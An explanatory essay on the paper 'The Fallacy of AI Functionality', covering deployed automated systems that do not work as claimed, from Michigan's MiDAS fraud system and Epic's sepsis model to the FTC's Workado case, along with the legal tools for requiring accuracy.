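# "The Fallacy of AI Functionality": the case for requiring that deployed AI works as claimed

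## What is the fallacy of AI functionality?

The fallacy of AI functionality is the mistake of debating how to govern an AI system while assuming that the system works. The name comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley), I. Elizabeth Kumar (Brown University), Aaron Horowitz (American Civil Liberties Union) and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (University of California, Los Angeles). They wrote it for the June 2022 meeting in Seoul of FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. By functionality they mean, roughly, whether a system does the job it was deployed to do. They argue that many deployed systems do not, that most writing on AI policy assumes they do, and that the question of whether a system works should come before the others.

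### The MiDAS case

The paper's first example is Brian Russell, who had drawn unemployment benefit in Michigan between jobs as an electrician. In 2014 the state recorded that he had committed fraud, though no official had looked at his file. A computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, had calculated that he owed about $22,000, made up of a supposed overpayment of $4,300, a 400 percent penalty, and interest. According to Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019), the state took more than $10,000 from his tax refunds in 2015 and 2016, and he learned of the accusation only when the first refund failed to arrive. He cut back on treatment for diabetes and lived for a time in a friend's basement. In early 2019 he still expected to have to declare bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues report that he did, and that the state eventually cleared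 him.

MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with what the claimant's former employer had reported. If the two disagreed about income or why the job ended, the system flagged possible fraud and treated the claimant as the one at fault. It then sent out a questionnaire, often to an address years out of date. If no answer came back within ten days, the system entered a finding of fraud. MiDAS therefore measured disagreement between two records and failure to reply, which the state took as intent to deceive. Statisticians would call this a failure of construct validity, meaning that a system does not measure what people take it to measure.

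Counts of the people harmed vary. Michigan Public (2017) reported more than 20,000 wrongful accusations and an error rate of 93 percent. Raji and colleagues also write "over 20,000", citing Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, which gives higher figures. By Charette's account, a review of the period from October 2013 to September 2015 found that the algorithm alone had decided 40,195 cases, 85 percent of them wrongly, or about 34,000. A person had taken some part in another 22,589 decisions, 44 percent of which were wrong. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people at about 40,000. Carr also reports that a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs in January 2024, ending the litigation.

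The unemployment agency had called MiDAS a huge success. The project was finished on time and under budget. Suspected fraud rose fivefold, and according to Charette, the agency's income from fraud findings and fines rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. The agency defended the system against internal warnings until September 2015, when it stopped letting the algorithm decide cases alone.

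### The argument

Raji and colleagues begin from cases like this one, including a tenant-screening product that attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who then spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Another is a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent. They use "AI" loosely enough to include MiDAS, which ran on simple rules, because vendors and agencies use the word that loosely too. Reported failures like these can show that broken systems reach the public and do serious harm, but not what share of deployed systems is broken. A benefits system from 2013 is also poor evidence about a language model built a decade later.

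"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the term "functionality assumption" for the unstated premise that the AI systems under discussion work, and finds this assumption in most areas of AI policy. For statements of AI principles, it relies on a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found few guidelines that even acknowledge that AI might not perform as advertised. The usual worry was that bad actors would misuse a product that performs well. Fairness researchers often study how much accuracy a model must give up to treat groups more equally, which presumes that the model was accurate, or at least useful, before the adjustment. (One of the papers criticised for this is by Selbst and Solon Barocas, from 2016.) Campaigns to "democratise" AI by widening access to tools and data also presume that it works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments relaxed data-sharing rules so that more people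 could build medical AI. Critics raised concerns about privacy and discrimination, but for some time hardly anyone checked whether the tools helped patients. Later studies found them unsuitable for clinical use.

The paper treats rules on explanation as a more mixed case. Engineers who want to see inside a model usually want to find out why it is failing, and people who demand an explanation to contest a decision can also expose a failure. But a right to learn how to improve one's chances next time, say by paying down a debt before reapplying for a loan, is useful only if the model's output tracks creditworthiness.

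Hiring software illustrates the fallacy most clearly. Raji and colleagues observe that auditors of these tools mostly check the four-fifths rule, a US employment rule of thumb that the selection rate for any protected group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 180 of the men and 120 of the women. Both rates are 30 percent, so the ratio is 1 and the tool passes the audit. If the tool had picked those 300 people by lottery, the audit result would have been the same, even though the employer would have paid for random selection. The calculation doesn't measure whether the people selected do the job better than the people rejected. The auditors assume they do, and Raji and colleagues complain that audits rarely mention any attempt to validate that assumption. MiDAS could have passed a similar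 test if it had falsely flagged men and women at similar rates.

Fears of misuse also assume that AI works. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" describes such fears using the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and turns them into a warning. Vinsel's example is researchers who write about disinformation as though recommendation algorithms could steer what people buy and how they vote, which is what the companies tell their advertisers. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for its psychological profiles of voters, turned out to have a product "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. On this view, a critic who warns the public about irresistible manipulation is doing the company's marketing. The paper also counts fears that humans will lose control of AI as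 criti-hype.

Criti-hype is a useful idea, but it applies only when the critic overrates the technology. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also applied it to warnings that language models would produce realistic text for misinformation campaigns, describing them as partly hyped. The paper was written months before the release of ChatGPT, and that judgement has not held up. The same criticism can exaggerate one product and accurately describe another, so calling it criti-hype requires evidence about the particular system.

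"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that assuming AI works leads people to overlook both harms and remedies. Someone who believes MiDAS works as a fraud detector will debate its transparency, or how to balance efficiency and privacy, and may never ask whether its accusations are true. That person will also tend to look for new AI legislation, even though consumer-protection and product law already deal with goods that fail.

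"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it "does not deserve its spot on the market". A product that works may still do harm, but deciding whether its benefits outweigh that harm is hard and often depends on people's values. The paper concedes that people can dispute what counts as accurate, but holds that such disputes are easier to settle by measurement than disputes about ethics, and harder for a company to dismiss.

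The asymmetry holds up well for MiDAS, since no plausible weighting of costs and benefits makes up for fraud findings that are wrong more than four times out of five. It is less secure for systems that fail less badly. A medical tool that misses a third of cases may be worthless in one hospital but a real help in another where the alternative is no screening, and deciding which it is requires weighing costs and benefits. The argument is sound if it is confined to systems that fail badly, as most of the paper's examples do.

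### What counts as working

All of this requires a definition of what it means for a system to work. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledges that it has no precise one, and considers three possible definitions.

The first is fitness for the product's intended use. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls this useful but incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. For example, no refinement will make a program meant to infer criminality from a person's face fit for that purpose. This objection is a little weak, since one could just say that such a program is unfit. The practical danger is that people who test a product against its intended use may never ask whether that use is possible.

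The second is that the product does what the vendor claims. The objection applies here, because a vendor chooses its own specifications and a system can meet them without solving the buyer's problem. If the seller of a system like MiDAS had promised only that it would find every mismatch between claimants' and employers' records, the system might have done so perfectly and still ruined Brian Russell.

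The third definition, meeting the expectations of stakeholders, is too broad. People may expect a system to respect their privacy or give them a hearing, and "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" aims to keep such ethical demands separate from performance. Stakeholders also disagree about whether a system meets their expectations. The agency that ran MiDAS was delighted with it for two years, even though it disappointed the people it flagged.

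Raji and colleagues classify the ways in which systems fail rather than choose one definition. These failures range from tasks that no system could perform to false claims by salespeople. "Working as claimed" means that a system performs in real use as its seller or deployer says it does. This corresponds to the second definition and is a narrower demand than theirs, and a seller can satisfy it by claiming very little. Raji and colleagues also want the task to be possible and the specification to fit the problem. They ask developers to investigate the limits of their products and state them honestly before release, and they would make "adequate assessment and communication of functionality" a minimum requirement for mass deployment.

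### Exceptions, and the case of NIST

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" recognizes some exceptions to its criticism. It credits the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidance on AI in medical software heavily emphasizes performance and does not take it for granted. It also credits the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, for requiring safety and performance checks before a product reaches the market, along with quality management for high-risk systems. However, it considered the draft more focused on exotic dangers such as manipulative systems and social scoring.

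They criticized the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then working out what makes AI trustworthy, more harshly. In their reading, NIST defined trustworthiness mainly by how willing people are to use a system, which makes it the public's job to trust rather than institutions' job to be reliable. NIST had also drawn on engineering standards for dependability but left out some of their most basic concepts, including systematic failure and "claim veracity", or whether what someone says about a system is true.

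Seven months after the conference, NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and its text addresses much of the paper's complaint. It warns organisations that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, whether or not they do, which comes close to stating the functionality assumption. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the basis for the others. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines these terms, takes its definitions from international standards. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. This definition of validation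 is very close to the paper's first definition of functionality, but it also requires proof.

NIST tells organisations to consider construct validity, demonstrate performance under conditions like those of real use, document how far the results generalise, and keep monitoring the system once it is running. It also tells them to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead at all. An agency that had followed these steps in 2013 would have had to compare a sample of MiDAS's fraud findings with the facts, and a small sample would have been enough.

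But no agency has to follow them, because the framework is voluntary. It sets no maximum level of risk, and each organisation decides how much error to tolerate. NIST is also inconsistent about which characteristics take priority. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition, but then says that organisations must balance the characteristics against one another. It describes a system that is secure and transparent but inaccurate as "undesirable", whereas Raji and colleagues would keep such a system off the market. NIST is now revising the text. According to a notice above the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to instruct the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions do not cover the passages on validity.

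NIST has answered the paper's question of what to check, but not who must check it. In Michigan, the second question was the important one. The agency's own staff had warned it, and many of its accusations were failing on appeal, but it was also receiving new income, about $66 million, that depended on its not checking.

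## In what ways do AI systems fail to work?

Raji and colleagues built their typology of failures from incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet of AI incidents and controversies to which journalism professionals contribute. It then held over 800 cases, and they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021. In each, someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They left out what they call "meta" failures, where the surrounding infrastructure or environment caused harm through the system. They then tagged each case with the element that failed or the cause of the failure, met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags, and ended with ten types in four groups. The cases that illustrate the types are well-known ones from the press and research, so they are not a random sample of the 283.

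| Group | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Nothing observable bears on the thing predicted | Reading criminality from faces |
| | Practically impossible | The data that the task needs do not exist | Predictive policing |
| Engineering failures | Design | Developers choose the wrong inputs, targets or balance of errors | Voice checks on UK English tests |
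| | Implementation | Developers carry out a reasonable plan badly | Idaho's Medicaid formula |
| | Missing safety features | Nothing catches an error that developers could foresee | A smoke alarm that users could silence by accident |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Real conditions differ from those in development | A search engine that overlooked the word "not" |
| | Adversarial attack | Someone sets out to fool the system | Printed masks that fool face recognition |
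| | Unanticipated interactions | People use the system in ways its designers did not plan for | Police searches with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | The seller makes a claim that is provably untrue | Human accountants presented as AI |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | The seller markets a product for a use it cannot reliably serve | Amazon's Rekognition, sold to police |

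### Impossible tasks

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". A model can find patterns in such data, but police and courts decide who is labeled a criminal in it. If they single out some kinds of people more than others, the model learns to predict whom they single out. An open letter from the Coalition for Critical Technology made this objection, arguing that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality comes from bias in the category of "criminal". A high score on a test set would not answer this objection, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels.

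Predictive policing is a less clear case of an impossible task, because forecasting where crime will happen is coherent and Raji and colleagues accept that crime has a fairly fixed definition. They call the task practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist and, in their view, never will. A model trained on police records predicts what police will record, which differs from actual crime because victims report some crimes more often than others, police find more crime where they patrol more, and some departments' records date from periods of unlawful policing.

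This problem is serious, but "impossible" overstates it. Records of murder are far more complete than records of drug dealing, so the argument has to be made separately for each offence. Whether a task is practically impossible also depends on who is building the system. The paper's medical example is IBM's attempt to extract treatment timelines from leukaemia records at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, where the doctors' notes were too fragmented. A developer with better records might have succeeded. Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that a critic may also need evidence of other kinds of failure.

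### Engineering failures

In 2011 the state of Idaho tried to build a formula to limit Medicaid assistance, which is publicly funded health coverage, for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it was told that the method was a trade secret. A class action then forced the state to disclose the method. The developers had meant to predict people's future needs from historical records, but had thrown out two-thirds of those records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries.

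The records that remained were probably a bigger problem than the loss of data. Whatever corrupted the discarded records may well have damaged some of the remaining ones too, and the people whose records survived may have had different needs from the people whose records did not. The paper counts this as an implementation failure because the plan was reasonable but the team carried it out with bad data. It also uses Idaho to illustrate missing safety features, because the officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results.

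Safety features matter most where developers can foresee an error but cannot fully prevent it. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could switch off with a wave of the hand. The company's tests had shown that the sensor could deactivate the alarm unintentionally. No sensor will recognise a wave every time, so the product needed a failsafe more than a better sensor.

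The paper's example of a design failure is the hardest of its cases to assess. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking the speaking part of an English test that foreign students could use to qualify for a UK visa. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then ran voice-recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared under more than one name. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes what followed. The software flagged 88 percent of the tests taken in the UK and overseas (58,464 of 66,471). Two trained listeners checked each match and rejected any they doubted, 42 percent in all. ETS declared 58 percent of the UK tests (33,663) invalid and another 39 percent questionable. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, revoked the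 visas of people with invalid results, and for two years it did so without expert advice on the voice evidence.

Raji and colleagues write that expert estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent, but the upper figure rests on a misreading. According to the National Audit Office, 30 percent was one expert's figure for how often human listeners make mistakes. If "error rate" means the share of invalid verdicts that were wrong, and each test stands for one person, the range of 1 to 30 percent would mean that ETS wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,100 people. The expert, whom the National Union of Students had commissioned, thought that the checks could have misclassified up to 2,000 people, about 6 percent of the invalid results.

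The Home Office's expert put the figure below 1 percent, or 350 cases. He started from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test and reasoned that the human listeners would have removed most of the remaining errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither heard many of the recordings. ETS had run no pilot and no control group for this test. The plausible range is therefore from a few hundred people to about 2,000, and would be hard to narrow now.

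Appeals do not settle the matter either. People with invalid or questionable results won about 3,600 of some 12,500 appeals, but mostly on human rights grounds. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. The person had proved their innocence in 17 percent of those, and the cheating was not proven in 57 percent. Courts did convict 25 people of organising fraud, and the National Audit Office thought it reasonable to conclude that cheating was widespread. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, though some may have left for other reasons.

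Raji and colleagues class this as a design failure because the system prioritized catching cheats so far above protecting the innocent. They admit they cannot be sure its developers tuned it that way. The software flagged 88 percent of tests, which fits their reading, but the listeners were a safeguard for the innocent, and they rejected two matches in five. The better-documented faults are that the system was not tested before use, which Raji and colleagues elsewhere treat as a failure of implementation, and that there was no good way to appeal, which they treat as a missing safety feature.

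The number of errors is known in a more recent case involving a different English test. Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 tests were wrongly marked and traced the errors to an automated system.

### The Epic sepsis model

For the people accused in the UK, the important number was the share of accusations that were false. An error rate alone does not give that share, which also depends on how many people were guilty. The same is true of medical alarms, for which there are much better data.

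Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients on their risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

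In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 of their own hospital's admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) give the study's other figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of admissions. The model flagged 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 percent of other patients unflagged (its specificity).

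The share of alerts that were correct follows from these three numbers. Of 1,000 patients, 66 have sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them and misses 44. The other 934 do not have sepsis, but the model flags 17 percent of them, or 159. That makes 181 alerts, of which 22 are correct, or 12 percent. In general:

share of alerts correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

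If only 3.3 percent of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 6 percent of alerts correct. A seller cannot truthfully promise a hospital what share of alerts will be correct without knowing how common the condition is there.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined what to predict differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict that doctors had already noticed something. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the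 one that mattered to hospitals or patients. This is a failure of construct validity, as with MiDAS.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen an alert threshold that flagged a broad group of patients. The spokesperson also said that in real time the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, about 7 percent of the study's sepsis cases. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because AUROC covers every possible threshold and a stricter one would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases the model already missed. The point about fine-tuning is fairer, but later studies of the same version still did not support Epic's claim. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites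 ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

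These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count came back, because the model cannot score them reliably. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there, not 60 percent. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

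In the newest validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where it ran silently and without local tuning. They measured its performance in two ways. The usual method takes one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis begins or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. By that method, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5 percent of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every true one.

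They then checked hour by hour whether the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after one goes off, which can let an early false alert suppress a later correct one. The AUROC then dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance.

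The second version works as claimed if the claim is an AUROC measured per hospitalisation, but that doesn't show whether it helps on a ward. False alarms that each take a nurse two minutes may be worth tolerating for a disease this deadly, unless there are so many that staff stop checking the alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, which would matter more than any of the accuracy figures.

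### Failures in use and in the sales pitch

Systems that pass their tests can still fail when other people use them. One year, the Las Vegas police ran almost half of their facial recognition searches on photographs classed as "non-suitable", which greatly raised the chance of identifying the wrong person. Other departments have uploaded sketches and pictures of celebrities. Raji and colleagues put at least part of the blame on the product, because its designers could have built in warnings or made it reject bad images.

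"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" illustrates robustness failures with a Google search query about what to do during a seizure, which a language model answered with a list of things *not* to do. As examples of deliberate attacks, the paper cites people fooling face detection with 3D-printed masks and software-generated make-up, but it notes that some research on such attacks assumes unrealistic adversaries.

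Communication failures concern what people say about a system. Some claims are false. The startup ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, while dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Other claims rely on tests that favor the system. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as a human's. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when they judged whole documents or used expert translators for comparison.

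Amazon's Rekognition illustrates this kind of failure. Facial recognition software gives each possible match a confidence score and reports those above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold produces more matches, including more false ones. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95 or 99 percent. That may have been right, but Amazon's blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80 or 85 percent, the higher settings appeared only deep in the manuals, and at least one police customer said it had not known of any need to change the default.

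### Limits and later versions of the typology

A set of 283 cases selected for failure cannot show how often AI fails. Measuring that requires starting from a list of products and checking them all, as Patel and colleagues tried to do for Epic's prediction tools. Five of these tools had enough outside studies to pool. Three scored below the range Epic had reported, one of them only slightly. A fourth, which predicts missed appointments, scored 0.62 against Epic's 0.77, though Epic gave no range for it. The fifth, which predicts when a patient will deteriorate, scored 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. These results are mixed and come from a single company, but they are better evidence of how often AI fails than any collection of scandals.

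The typology also gives little help in deciding which failures matter most. The main text does not break down the 283 cases by type, and the types overlap, as Idaho and the English tests both show. They overlap partly because impossibility is a property of the task, bad implementation is something the developer did, and misrepresentation is something the seller did, so one product can easily have all three problems.

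Researchers can force each failure into a single type. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) does this for 125 failures involving "skills", which are packaged instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular job. Faults in how the skill carried out the task accounted for 86 of them, and only 2 arose because the agent should not have used the skill at all. Developers can use these counts to decide where to start. But the counts cover one narrow kind of software, and researchers can trace its faults more closely than those described in a newspaper story.

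Researchers have since applied the idea of functionality failure to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and Raji helped to write, has a section on "product functionality issues". The report classes these issues as malfunctions, alongside bias and loss of control. The 2022 paper had called fears about loss of control "extremely premature".

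Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) extended the 2022 typology most fully in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, applying it to 499 reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They split implementation failure into hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), failures of common sense, and failure to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. Because so many of the incidents came from how people used the systems, they also added types for use, for a total of 14. They allowed several types per incident, which suits cases such as the lawyers who filed AI-generated falsehoods in court, where the model had to produce false material and the lawyers had to file it without checking. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) has since used 14 failure modes of this kind in survey research.

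The incident counts fit poorly with the 2022 argument. Problems of use appeared in 301 of the 499 incidents, and problems of development and evaluation in 118. Malicious use alone, much of it deepfakes, accounted for 198, while hallucination accounted for 56. A typical deepfake fraud harms its victim because the software does exactly what its user wants.

Li and colleagues warn that the press probably over-reports sensational cases such as deepfakes, and that companies have little reason to publish faults they find in their own products. Their proportions also can't be compared with those in the 2022 set, because Raji and colleagues had removed incidents where the technology had not failed. Even so, a rule requiring AI to work as claimed would do little about the largest category of harm that Li and colleagues found.

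## Which laws can require AI to work as claimed?

Raji and colleagues argue that US law can already address many of the failures they describe, mostly through consumer protection. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. The legal tools they list differ in who can use them and what that party must prove.

| Legal tool | Who can act | What they must show | Usual remedy |
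|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general under similar state laws | A material claim or omission likely to mislead consumers | An order to stop, then monitoring and penalties for later violations |
| Unfair practices | FTC; attorneys general in many states | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The same |
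| Product liability | Anyone the product injures | A defect made the product unsafe and caused the injury | Damages for the injury |
| Implied warranties | Buyers and some third parties | The product is unfit for its ordinary purpose, or for a special purpose the seller knew about | Roughly the price paid |
| Fraud | Victims; prosecutors in criminal cases | A knowing falsehood that the victim relied on | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages or criminal penalties |
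| Discrimination law | People whom a selection tool disadvantages | The tool screens out a protected group and does not predict what it should | Depends on the statute |
| Due process | People subject to government decisions | The decision was arbitrary | Depends on the case |

The FTC has the broadest authority of any federal consumer agency. In a deception case, it does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. The claim can also be implicit, for example when a product's design suggests a function that the product lacks. Raji and colleagues think this power is especially well suited to products sold for impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from faces, because offering such a product is itself a misleading claim.

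The power over unfair practices is wider and more controversial, because it does not depend on what the seller said. The FTC has used it against companies whose weak security let outsiders steal customers' data. Raji and colleagues infer that the power could also cover AI failures that outsiders help cause, if the failures are foreseeable and harmful. Other agencies have narrower powers. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of physically dangerous goods, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees lending.

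Discrimination claims are easier to win when a tool does not work. An employer whose hiring test screens out more women than men can defend the test by showing that it predicts job performance, which is impossible if the test predicts nothing. Suppliers may be liable too. The ACLU (2026), in a comment to the FTC, cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed against a maker of screening software. The claimant had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs for which employers used the company's tools. But claimants must first show a disparity between groups, so the hiring lottery that satisfies the four-fifths rule would escape such claims, however useless it was.

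Due process matters most for MiDAS, because consumer law fits that case badly. The buyer was a state agency that was pleased with the product, and the people who were accused had bought nothing. They could sue because the federal and state constitutions forbid governments to take property arbitrarily, and the class action that ended in the $20 million settlement was a due-process case.

### Workado and the 98 percent claim

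Workado, an Arizona company, sold an "AI Content Detector" that highlighted sentences likely to have been written by a language model. For about a year starting in September 2023, it offered unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

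According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it for its customers' purposes. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 percent figure came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent and it caught only 53.2 percent of AI-written passages.

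When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53 percent as the tool's accuracy, and a senior official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That confuses two different measures. Suppose that both published figures come from one test, with equal numbers of human and AI passages. Overall accuracy is then the average of the share of AI text caught and the share of human text cleared, so the model must have cleared 95.8 percent of human text:

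(53.2 + 95.8) ÷ 2 = 74.5

Given 1,000 passages of each kind, it would flag 532 of the AI passages and 42 of the human ones, so 93 percent of its flags would be correct. A coin toss would flag 500 of each. On these assumptions, the tool would miss almost half of the AI passages but seldom flag a human one. A rule against false claims can cover a tool that falls far short of its advertising, as this one did, even if the tool is not worthless.

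The FTC charged that Workado's 98 percent claim was false, misleading, or unsubstantiated when the company made it, so the agency did not have to prove the claim false. In practice, a seller who advertises a figure must already have evidence for it.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, bars it from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, by methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must keep its test data, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use. The last requirement addresses the fault in this case, since nobody could have justified testing a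 marketing tool on research abstracts. The order runs for 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. It is less clear how much evidence will be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), noted that standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

Subscribers received an email saying that the FTC had found no proof behind the 98 percent claim, that the company had stopped making it, and that the company hoped they would still use the tool "as a guide" to improve their writing. The order provides no refunds and leaves the product on sale. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient. The public may not see the evidence either. The FTC's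 *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of it online, but the final order omits that duty.

### The FTC's record since 2024

Workado is unusual among the FTC's AI cases because it depended on a measured error rate. In September 2024 the agency announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of the five were familiar business-opportunity schemes with AI added to the sales pitch. Another early target, DoNotPay, sold a "robot lawyer" and became subject to a final order in January 2025. The FTC's list of AI cases also includes Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based security scanners and settled allegations that it made false claims.

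Later cases follow the same pattern. By DLA Piper's count (2026), the FTC filed three cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. One was against Air AI, which sold AI services and licences to small businesses with promises of large earnings. According to the FTC, the proposed settlement carries an $18 million judgment, but the defendants would pay only $50,000 because they cannot pay the full amount.

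In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations their devices had picked up. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and simply resold email lists bought from data brokers, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). The three firms must pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). Anyone who feared that this product was spying on them was engaging in criti-hype, because the fear relied on the sellers' own claims about what it did.

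The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Raji and colleagues do not discuss, comes closer to requiring accuracy itself. It requires companies that compile reports on people, including tenant-screening reports, to follow reasonable procedures to make those reports accurate, regardless of what the companies advertise. The ACLU cites the FTC's use of the act against RealPage, the company behind Davone Jackson's false arrest record, and a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. The act protects the person described in the report as well as the buyer, but does not cover most other AI products.

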